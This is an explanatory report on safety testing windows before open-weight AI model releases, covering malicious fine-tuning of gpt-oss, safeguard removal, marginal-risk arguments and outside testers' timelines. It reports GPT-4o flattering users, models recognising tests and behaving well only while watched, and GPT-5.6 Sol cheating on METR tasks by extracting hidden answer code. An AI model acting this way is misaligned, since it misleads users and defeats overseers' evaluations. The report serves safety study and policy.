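# Safety windows before the release of open-weight AI models

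## What an open-weight release is and why it cannot be undone

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone may download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it without permission. Users can reach a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host, such as a chat website or an application programming interface (API) that takes requests from other software. The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer or host controls.

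The developer of a closed model can keep testing and correcting it after launch, or even withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so any necessary testing and warnings must come before release. There is no agreement on how long that should take.

Most developers who publish a model's weights keep the training data and training code private, although people often call open-weight models "open source". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international survey of AI safety research, describe a range of access levels, from least to most open: no access outside the company, access through an app, access through an API, an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), downloadable weights, and weights published together with data and code. The step to downloadable weights is the one that matters for questions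 of timing. Zhang (2026) makes the same distinction in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, because before that step a developer can still update safety filters, revoke access, watch how people use the model or shut it down.

### What a developer gives up

Requests to a closed model pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can look for patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. Once a model's weights are published, the developer no longer sees the requests people make to their own copies. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that the developer then cannot tell when someone has used the model to cause harm, or attribute the harm to anyone afterwards. It adds that even closed providers, who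 see the requests, know little about what people do with the answers.

Developers also lose the power to ban users, because a copy on someone's own computer has no account to close. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list identity checks and the enforcement of usage policies among the tools that depend on a central service. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but many don't. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 open-weight models have permissive licences of the kind common in open-source software, which do not allow limits on use. Another 17.8% have custom licences that include a usage policy. To enforce such a policy, the developer would have to learn of a breach and find the person responsible. Tse and colleagues also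 note that use restrictions are often lost when people alter a model and upload the new version.

The host of a closed model can correct a fault once for everybody, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version. Each user decides whether to switch, and an attacker who prefers the old version will keep it. Users can also switch off filters that run alongside the model and train away the refusals that the developer trained in. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this. As Tse and colleagues observe, one capable team can strip the safeguards and share the result, and others then only have to download it.

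A developer can only partly withdraw an open-weight model. It can delete its own files, and hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove copies. Bengio and colleagues regard such removals as a significant barrier to casual misusers. But anyone who has already saved a copy keeps it, and determined people can find one hosted elsewhere. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason when he postponed the company's gpt-oss models in July 2025 for more safety tests: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*).

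Being closed does not make a model safe. Users get around the safeguards on hosted models too, and thieves could take the weights, which would amount to a release nobody had prepared for. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. The advantage of a closed model is that its developer can respond when something goes wrong.

### Two withdrawals

Two episodes show how much that is worth. In the first, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them on to impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The company watched early use for two days. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives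 before each conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and all of them got the old model back without having to do anything.

The second episode happened a year earlier, in mid-April 2024, when a Microsoft research team released WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it within hours. In a statement of April 16, which Android Authority reproduced, the team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required pre-release check for abusive or offensive output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. At least one company that sold access to computers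 running such models, OctoAI, had also added WizardLM-2. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes putting the model online almost as Microsoft was pulling it, and invited readers to try it.

Microsoft acted within hours, while OpenAI needed about four days to begin its full rollback, yet OpenAI's withdrawal worked and Microsoft's did not. Reacting quickly after release is therefore a poor substitute for having time before it, at least when others may have copied the model.

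Neither case involved a dangerous ability, and the WizardLM-2 release was not a disaster. The model was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, whose weights were already public, and the missing test was for offensive text. The episode shows how copies spread but gives little evidence of what they did.

The GPT-4o case also shows that a longer wait before release may not be enough, because what a developer does with the time matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks and went ahead. Two days of ordinary use then revealed the problem. With an open-weight model, that would have been too late to undo the release, and another month of the same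 tests might not have revealed the problem any sooner.

### What openness gives and what waiting costs

Releasing a model's weights has benefits as well as risks; otherwise, the right choice would be never to release them. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly, check its developer's claims and look for flaws that the developer overlooked. Some safety research is hard to do without open weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, credits work on open weights with showing how shallow models' trained refusals are.

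Private hosting is another benefit. A hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own machines, keep its records there, and use the model without an internet connection. Open weights also let people adapt a model to specialized uses. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so hardly anyone can build one from scratch for a minority language or for medical note-taking, but many more people can fine-tune an existing one. Openness also spreads control. When only a few companies hold capable models, those companies decide what the models will do and who may use them.

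Z.ai and Thinking Machines both praise openness, but they also publish open-weight models and so have a commercial interest in it. Bengio and colleagues list much the same benefits, but write that these may outweigh the added risk in the case of models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk the decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the condition about dangerous models, though that condition is the important part for any model that might need a safety window.

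Delaying a release postpones all of these benefits, and it may postpone some gains in safety too. People who defend computer systems want capable models to find and repair flaws, and many of them have no other way to get one. In the mathematical model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), withholding an AI model delays only those who lack another route to the same ability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign model, while a volunteer who maintains free software probably can't. If such attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders longer. But releasing it also helps opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and some losses are permanent. Each of the four release policies Commey compares performs best under some set of assumptions.

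A developer that waits too long to release a model's weights can end the wait whenever it likes, but one that releases them too early can never take them back. Users lose the model's benefits during a delay, which can be serious for a defender who needs it then. The irreversibility of release is a good reason to wait for information that could change the decision, but it gives no reason to wait when no such information is coming and nobody is using the time to prepare.

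### The window and its parts

The *pre-release window* is the time between finishing a model and publishing its weights. Within it, the *evaluation window* is the time when testers have access to the model, and the *notification window* is the time between telling selected outsiders about the model's dangerous abilities and publishing its weights.

The evaluation window is for finding out what the model can do, while the notification window gives other people time to act on the findings. According to Thinking Machines, the American developer Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. If an open-weight model could do the same, the makers of those systems would want to know before its weights were public. Such a model may come soon, since Bengio and colleagues estimated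 in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

The evaluation and notification windows can overlap. Suppose a developer finishes a model on March 1 and gives testers access from March 5 to March 25. On March 15, the testers discover that the model is very good at finding flaws in a widely used program. The developer warns the program's maintainers that day and publishes the weights on April 14. The evaluation window lasts 20 days and the notification window 30, but they overlap for ten days, so the whole pre-release window is only 44 days. If the developer had waited for the testers' final report before warning the maintainers, they would have had only 20 days to prepare, or publication would have had to move to April 24.

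Developers often keep adjusting a supposedly finished model until shortly before release. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the training data, the later stages of training or the tools that the model can use change materially. A late improvement can therefore reopen the evaluation window.

Outsiders can also cut the time short. If someone leaks the weights on April 1, the maintainers in the example have had 17 days' notice instead of 30, and any remaining testing can no longer inform a decision about release. If a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model that day, it damages the notification window nearly as much, because attackers now have the ability from another source, but the developer's own weights remain private and its testers can continue. Commey writes the condition for a useful head start as *T*<sub>P</sub> < min(*T*<sub>S</sub>, *τ*),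 where *T*<sub>P</sub> is when the chosen defenders have their protection in place, *T*<sub>S</sub> is when capable attackers obtain an equivalent model by any route, and *τ* is the planned date of publication. The protection must be in place before both *T*<sub>S</sub> and *τ*, and the developer sets only *τ*.

Three other terms often come up in debates about these periods. An *embargo* is an agreement to keep information secret until a set date. Software companies have long used embargoes to fix flaws before the public learns of them. *Staged access* means widening access in steps, for example from vetted partners to a public service to downloadable weights, as Z.ai did with its GLM-5.3 model. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible.

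If a rival publishes a comparable model while a developer waits, the marginal risk of the developer's own release drops, and the case for holding it back weakens. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small risk and together add a large one. A developer that compares its model only with the last release will find the added risk small almost every time.

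A developer with a finished model therefore has to set a release date, knowing that each day of waiting has a downside and that someone else may end the wait first. How long a wait is justified, and what should testers and defenders get done during it?

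## The tests an open-weight model needs before release

A common way to test a model's safety is to send it harmful requests and count the refusals. For an open-weight model, a high count is weak evidence of safety, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Testers therefore need to know what the model could do if it stopped refusing, which they can't learn while it still refuses.

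*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how far the test scores of a published model and a further-trained copy can differ. The researchers, who work at OpenAI, tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the published version scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy the researchers had trained further scored above their human-expert baseline of about 20%.

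In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counts 7,000 open-weight models whose safeguards have been deliberately removed. CFG, a European think tank, reports hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most hope to make removing them laborious. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude that prompting alone cannot fully assess the realistic risks of an open-weight model, and that the bad behaviour it uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

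The published version still needs testing, since most people will use the model unmodified and companies will build products on it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should test their models both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. Its review of leading developers' disclosures found that the developers rarely do both.

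### The order of work

No agreed standard tells a developer what to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of policy on open-weight AI, finds wide differences between developers and no common rules for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Still, the tests that a few developers have described suggest a sensible order. The developer should

1. freeze the version it means to publish;
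2. test that version with its safeguards on;
3. remove the refusals and test again;
4. run worst-case fine-tuning, which means training the model further, under controlled conditions, to find the most harm it could do in hostile hands;
5. compare the results with those of models that people can already get;
6. decide whether to release the weights, wait or keep the model closed.

A developer needs to freeze the model before testing it because a result for one version may not hold for the next. OpenAI did not fully do this with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final copy, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports tests on the release version. After fine-tuning, the near-final copy scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. In the model card, o3 scored higher. A one-point difference in either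 direction hardly matters by itself, but OpenAI justified the release partly by arguing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3.

Tests with the safeguards on show ordinary users and hosting companies what to expect. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b refused forbidden requests about as reliably as o4-mini, a comparable closed model, and resisted known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) about as well. It was worse than o4-mini at following a host's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. In one such test, it followed the host's instructions 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI left it to the companies using the weights to address this, and they are free to train the model further.

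Removing a model's refusals lets testers check whether it can do the tasks it would otherwise refuse. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused unsafe requests and scored as well as the original on a general science benchmark. If that version fails a dangerous task, it probably can't do the task, at least with its current tools and training.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

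An attacker can remove a model's refusals and also train it to be better at the harmful task. A biology company might do much the same training for innocent reasons. Wallace and colleagues therefore imagined an adversary with machine-learning skills, good training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This adversary could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot with a finished one. The researchers took on this role themselves, using OpenAI's best internal training methods, and called the exercise "malicious fine-tuning".

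The tests of gpt-oss covered biology and hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve AI systems, because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold for that danger and was unlikely to reach it with a little extra training.

For biology, they trained the model to do research with a web browser and gave it public and internal biology data. The data included laboratory procedures with planted errors, because in early experiments the model had lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. They then ran four tests: the long-form threat questions, the test of hands-on knowledge, and two tests of finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures.

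The fine-tuned model was strong on written knowledge. Despite the extra training, it scored below the expert baselines of 54% and 36.4% on the two tests of finding mistakes. It scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge and lower on everything else.

The closest open-weight rivals to gpt-oss were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but mostly by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on hands-on knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on one of the error-finding tests, and within noise of all three on the threat questions. Its lead was statistically significant only on the other error-finding test.

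SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with, so the study underestimated what an attacker could get out of the rivals. Any result where a rival matched gpt-oss is therefore a cautious one, because the rival had no special training. But where gpt-oss led, nobody can tell how much of the lead came from the model itself and how much from the fine-tuning.

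To test the model's hacking ability, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions. They then tested it on professional-level puzzles they had held back and on five simulated computer networks. The training raised scores on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model is three points behind o3. Without help, no model completed an attack on any of the simulated networks.

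The fine-tuning could unlock little because the original model had never refused the hacking tests. It failed because it managed its time badly, used its tools poorly and gave up too early on approaches that were working. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker searching public code in private might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

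OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond the help they could get otherwise.

### The outside review and the delay

OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method. The reviewers were SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has published its own account of the work (METR, 2025). They read an early draft of the study, descriptions of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, and then questioned the researchers for an hour. The reviewers did not repeat the fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have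 the equipment and skills for experiments of this size.

Reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. The changes included adding training data on debugging procedures, replacing an outdated virology test, and building a new error-finding test from procedures not available online, so that no model could have seen the answers.

Only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days were in scope for METR's review, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says it changed no conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study.

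METR's most important unmet request was for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not whether OpenAI set the thresholds in the right place. According to METR, o3 was close to High, having beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but the one on finding errors in procedures. Since gpt-oss roughly matches o3 on SecureBio's tests, it also seems to have been fairly near the threshold, and much of the reassurance that it was below comes from one kind of test.

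OpenAI delayed its open-weight release twice. It first postponed the June 2025 launch because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*, a reason with no obvious connection to safety. On July 11, with the launch due the following week, Altman postponed it again to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", as quoted by BGR. He did not know how long that would take. The models came out on August 5, according to Fortune (2025), 25 days after Altman's announcement and roughly three weeks later than planned.

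Those three weeks are one of the few public examples of a developer holding back open weights specifically to test them. OpenAI had started its fine-tuning work earlier and did not announce which tests remained, so the three weeks are not a measure of how long the tests take.

The models available for comparison also changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. At first, the main open-weight rival was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Then Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out, and OpenAI found both competitive with its fine-tuned model. It concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The rival releases made gpt-oss look safer to publish, even though its own abilities were no less dangerous than before.

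### Inkling and the wider record

Thinking Machines describes a similar but less detailed set of tests for Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open-weight models it released in 2026. The company ran three groups of tests itself. The first covered dangerous knowledge and skills in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The second covered harmful requests more broadly, including cases where the model could use tools. The third paired harmful prompts with similar but harmless ones in text, images and audio across 17 languages, which could also reveal whether a model refuses too much.

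Four outside organisations had early access to the models. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, and FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research tested for loss of control, including scheming and sabotage. None found abilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Where safeguards were the issue, none found them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

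Thinking Machines also trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, ran the dangerous-skills tests again, and found no new help for an attacker. The company calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes only removing refusals, without the additional training in biology or hacking that OpenAI carried out. The omission may not have changed much, since Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their biology gains to removing refusals and adding the browser. But they studied one model in 2025, and Thinking Machines has published no scores for judging how close Inkling came to a dangerous level.

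Even so, Inkling seems to have had more testing than most. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* for the research organisation RAND. They argue that existing evaluations, largely designed for closed models, fail to account for risks particular to open weights, and they propose other approaches. They also reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from the start of 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of their criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

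This suggests that gpt-oss is a poor guide to what usually happens before a release. It doesn't mean that 36 dangerous model families were released untested, since a weak model may do little harm however badly its developer tests it. For most developers, the practical question is whether they will run tests suited to open weights at all, and a longer evaluation window would not ensure that they do.

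### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both relied heavily on the claim that their models posed little marginal risk. If an attacker can already download a model that is just as good at the harmful task, delaying another one protects almost nobody and deprives ordinary users of its benefits. A rule that ignored this would delay many harmless releases.

The argument works best for models well behind the frontier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that the risks of these models are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. An open-weight model that leads its field also has no comparable model to serve as a baseline.

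The comparison is hard even for followers. Zhang notes that marginal-risk claims need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. The choice of baseline can determine whether a release appears to add risk. A closed model such as o3 is a doubtful baseline because its developer can still withdraw it. Other open-weight models are a fairer comparison, but their developers may never have measured what they can do after hostile fine-tuning.

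Bengio and colleagues raise a bigger difficulty, which is that small steps add up. Suppose that experts would regard a score of 60 on some test as dangerous, that the best downloadable model scores 40, and that developers treat a lead of four points as negligible. After five releases, each four points better than the last, the best model would score 60, and the rule would have allowed every release. The numbers are invented, but fine-tuned gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1-0528 by about four points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. CFG makes the same complaint more sharply, calling the basis for OpenAI's decision a "moving target". It also objects that OpenAI decided without external oversight, which is a fair criticism of the decision, though outsiders did influence the tests.

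The baseline has risen a long way since the summer of 2025, when neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network unaided. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The two tasks are too different to show how fast models improved. But a developer that compared its new model only with GLM-5.3 could have found almost no marginal risk, even if the new model could carry out the same attacks.

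The same weights can also become more dangerous after release as people build better tools around them, collect better training data and find better ways to use extra computing power. Wallace and colleagues say they might have underestimated gpt-oss because their datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try putting back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. METR's brief did not require the reviewers to consider what would follow if a biology start-up retrained the model extensively and published the result, which others could then build on without paying for the retraining.

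Better tools raise the abilities of rival models too, so a finding that one model adds little risk beyond the others may stay true for years while the danger from all of them grows. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding how long to wait than whether a model is dangerous. A developer can reasonably shorten the wait when an equally capable model is already public. But before testing, it still needs to fix a level of ability at which it will stop and warn people, whatever its rivals have published.

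### How long the steps take

Developers publish much more about what they tested than about how long it took. The most specific figures are for the outside review of gpt-oss. OpenAI calls it a "multi-week process", and the limit for acting on a recommendation was 14 business days, or nearly three weeks. Removing refusals is probably much quicker, since Casper reports that current defences fail after dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning, each a small adjustment to the weights. A careful developer also has to check that the fine-tuning hasn't damaged the model's abilities.

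Running an existing automated test probably takes days. Making a new one takes longer because people have to do much of the work. For the new error-finding test, specialists with doctorates wrote up more than 100 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. After experts checked one another's work, the researchers kept 52 procedures, and 12 specialists then took the test to provide a human score.

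Much of this work can happen before the window opens. OpenAI tried its fine-tuning method on o4-mini first and sent those results to the reviewers, so they could criticise the method without waiting for the final gpt-oss. A developer that prepares its tests, training data and reviewers while the model is in training needs the window only to test and fine-tune the frozen version, act on the results and make the last comparisons. A developer that starts preparing when the model is finished will need weeks more to gather the same evidence.

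Fixing a problem found in testing can take far longer than finding it. One promising protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, this was over ten times more effective at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. OpenAI had less success with a milder version. It roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. A developer may discover that its filtering failed only at the end of a long training run, and Casper and colleagues warn that it may then have to retrain the model from scratch. A window of a few weeks is too short for retraining, so the developer would have to keep the model closed or accept the risk.

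Even with more time, clean test results cannot prove that a model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer's comparison with other models also goes out of date while it waits. OpenAI had to redo part of its comparison when two rival models appeared, and any developer that waits will need to repeat the comparison shortly before release.

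## How much time outside testers get

The developer of an unreleased model decides when outside testers first get access and how long they can test it. In the cases that developers of closed models have disclosed, most testers had between three working days and three weeks.

miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list on the blogging site Substack, collects the published figures. It quotes them from testers' reports and from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and tests. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research. The list's author made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers to consult the originals. Other accounts support two of the entries. METR writes in its own report that it received access to GPT-5 four weeks before release, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External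 Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, give a week or less for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other durations below rest on the list's quotations. The last row comes from METR (2026), whose report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the kinds of access it had but gives no dates. The final column counts Mondays to Fridays and ignores public holidays. CAISI is the American government's counterpart to UK AISI.

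| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed time | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | September 3 to 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | About 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First access four weeks before release; three weeks of work | 20 of access, 15 of work |
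| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | First access 7 days before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
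| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First access 12 days before release; duration not stated | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Unknown |

These times may not be typical. miclchen left out models whose developers disclosed no duration, and every listed model is a closed one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A developer that gave testers a month might be more willing to disclose this than one that gave them two days. If so, the usual window is shorter than those listed, but nobody has the data to check.

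Some of the listed periods are longer. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. Outsiders tested successive versions of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024. Neither figure measures how long any one person had access.

### Calendar days and working days

For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks may be the same period, since three weeks contain 15 working days. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 working days. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days, from one Thursday to the next, and six of those were weekdays.

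The date of first access is also a poor guide to how long the testing took. METR received GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release on August 7. It evaluated the model in three weeks and had preliminary results by August 1, which left OpenAI six days to respond. UK AISI started testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13 and continued for eight days. Anthropic released the model on Monday, November 24, so it had at most one working day between the end of those tests and the launch.

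OpenAI planned to keep testing GPT-5.6 Sol while a small group of partners used a limited preview, so late results could still be useful. With open weights, an evaluation window that runs up to publication leaves no time to use the last results.

Days don't measure effort very well either, because the number of testers varies a lot. Charnock and colleagues assume it stays the same when they compare short and long windows. Microsoft had more than 70 experts work on GPT-5 over several weeks, according to miclchen, though Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and hardly an independent tester. A large government institute might do more in eight days than a small nonprofit could in 20. However, extra staff can't speed up everything, because testers often need their first results before they know what to examine next.

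### Testing a version that later changes

METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved before the model was final. UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. METR did get the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A longer window can increase the difference between the model that outside testers examine and the one that is released. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during 20 business days that the testers' version is no longer a good guide to the released one. A developer that starts the window before the model is finished can advertise a long window even if nobody outside the company saw the finished model during it.

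Developers could get round this by giving testers an early copy to design and debug their tests, and then the frozen version for a final run. In a 20-day window, testers might spend 15 days on the early copy and five on the frozen one. The developer would also need to tell them what had changed, so that they could judge whether five days was enough.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

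Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and a second the following Monday, then released the model on Thursday, February 5. Even if Apollo kept its access until the day before the release, it had only eight working days with the second checkpoint. miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its real testing window was shorter than the dates suggest. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted in the list, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it gave no formal assessment of the model.

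*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical commentary published on the website LessWrong, attributes the difficulty to the model's awareness that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Running the old tests for longer doesn't solve this, so testers have to build situations that the model can't easily tell from real use.

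The commentary's complaint that Anthropic treats this outcome as a minor procedural detail is reasonable, although Apollo was right to withhold an assessment it couldn't support. The lack of a verdict isn't evidence that the model was either dangerous or safe. Anthropic released it anyway, after shorter tests by UK AISI and CAISI. A developer can't recall open weights after release, so if a tester says it needs more time, the developer has to decide before release whether to wait for the results.

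METR ran into a related problem when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

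METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities. Like Apollo, METR needed time to make better tests. A few more days of running the same tasks would probably not have produced a robust measurement, because METR had no usable data on several of the most informative long tasks after discarding the attempts in which the model cheated.

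### The 20-business-day standard

Two documents name 20 business days, or about four weeks, as a suitable period for testing. Neither makes it a fixed legal minimum, and they use the figure slightly differently.

The better known of the two is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Thirteen independent experts developed this voluntary code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, but they can also show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

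The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models. Under one of its appendices, developers that sign the Code undertake to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time must suit the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.

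The 20 days therefore illustrate what signatories promise. miclchen's quotation leaves out the words "For example", and Charnock and colleagues at one point call the period a requirement, which makes it sound firmer than it is. A signatory could defend a shorter window for a familiar test on a slightly improved model, but would have a harder time defending three days for a new kind of model that needed new tests.

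The same standard applies to a developer's own evaluation team and to outsiders. However, a signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. That period does not include the time needed for testing. A developer that opened such a call only when its model was finished, and then gave testers another 20 business days to test it, would need eight weeks in all.

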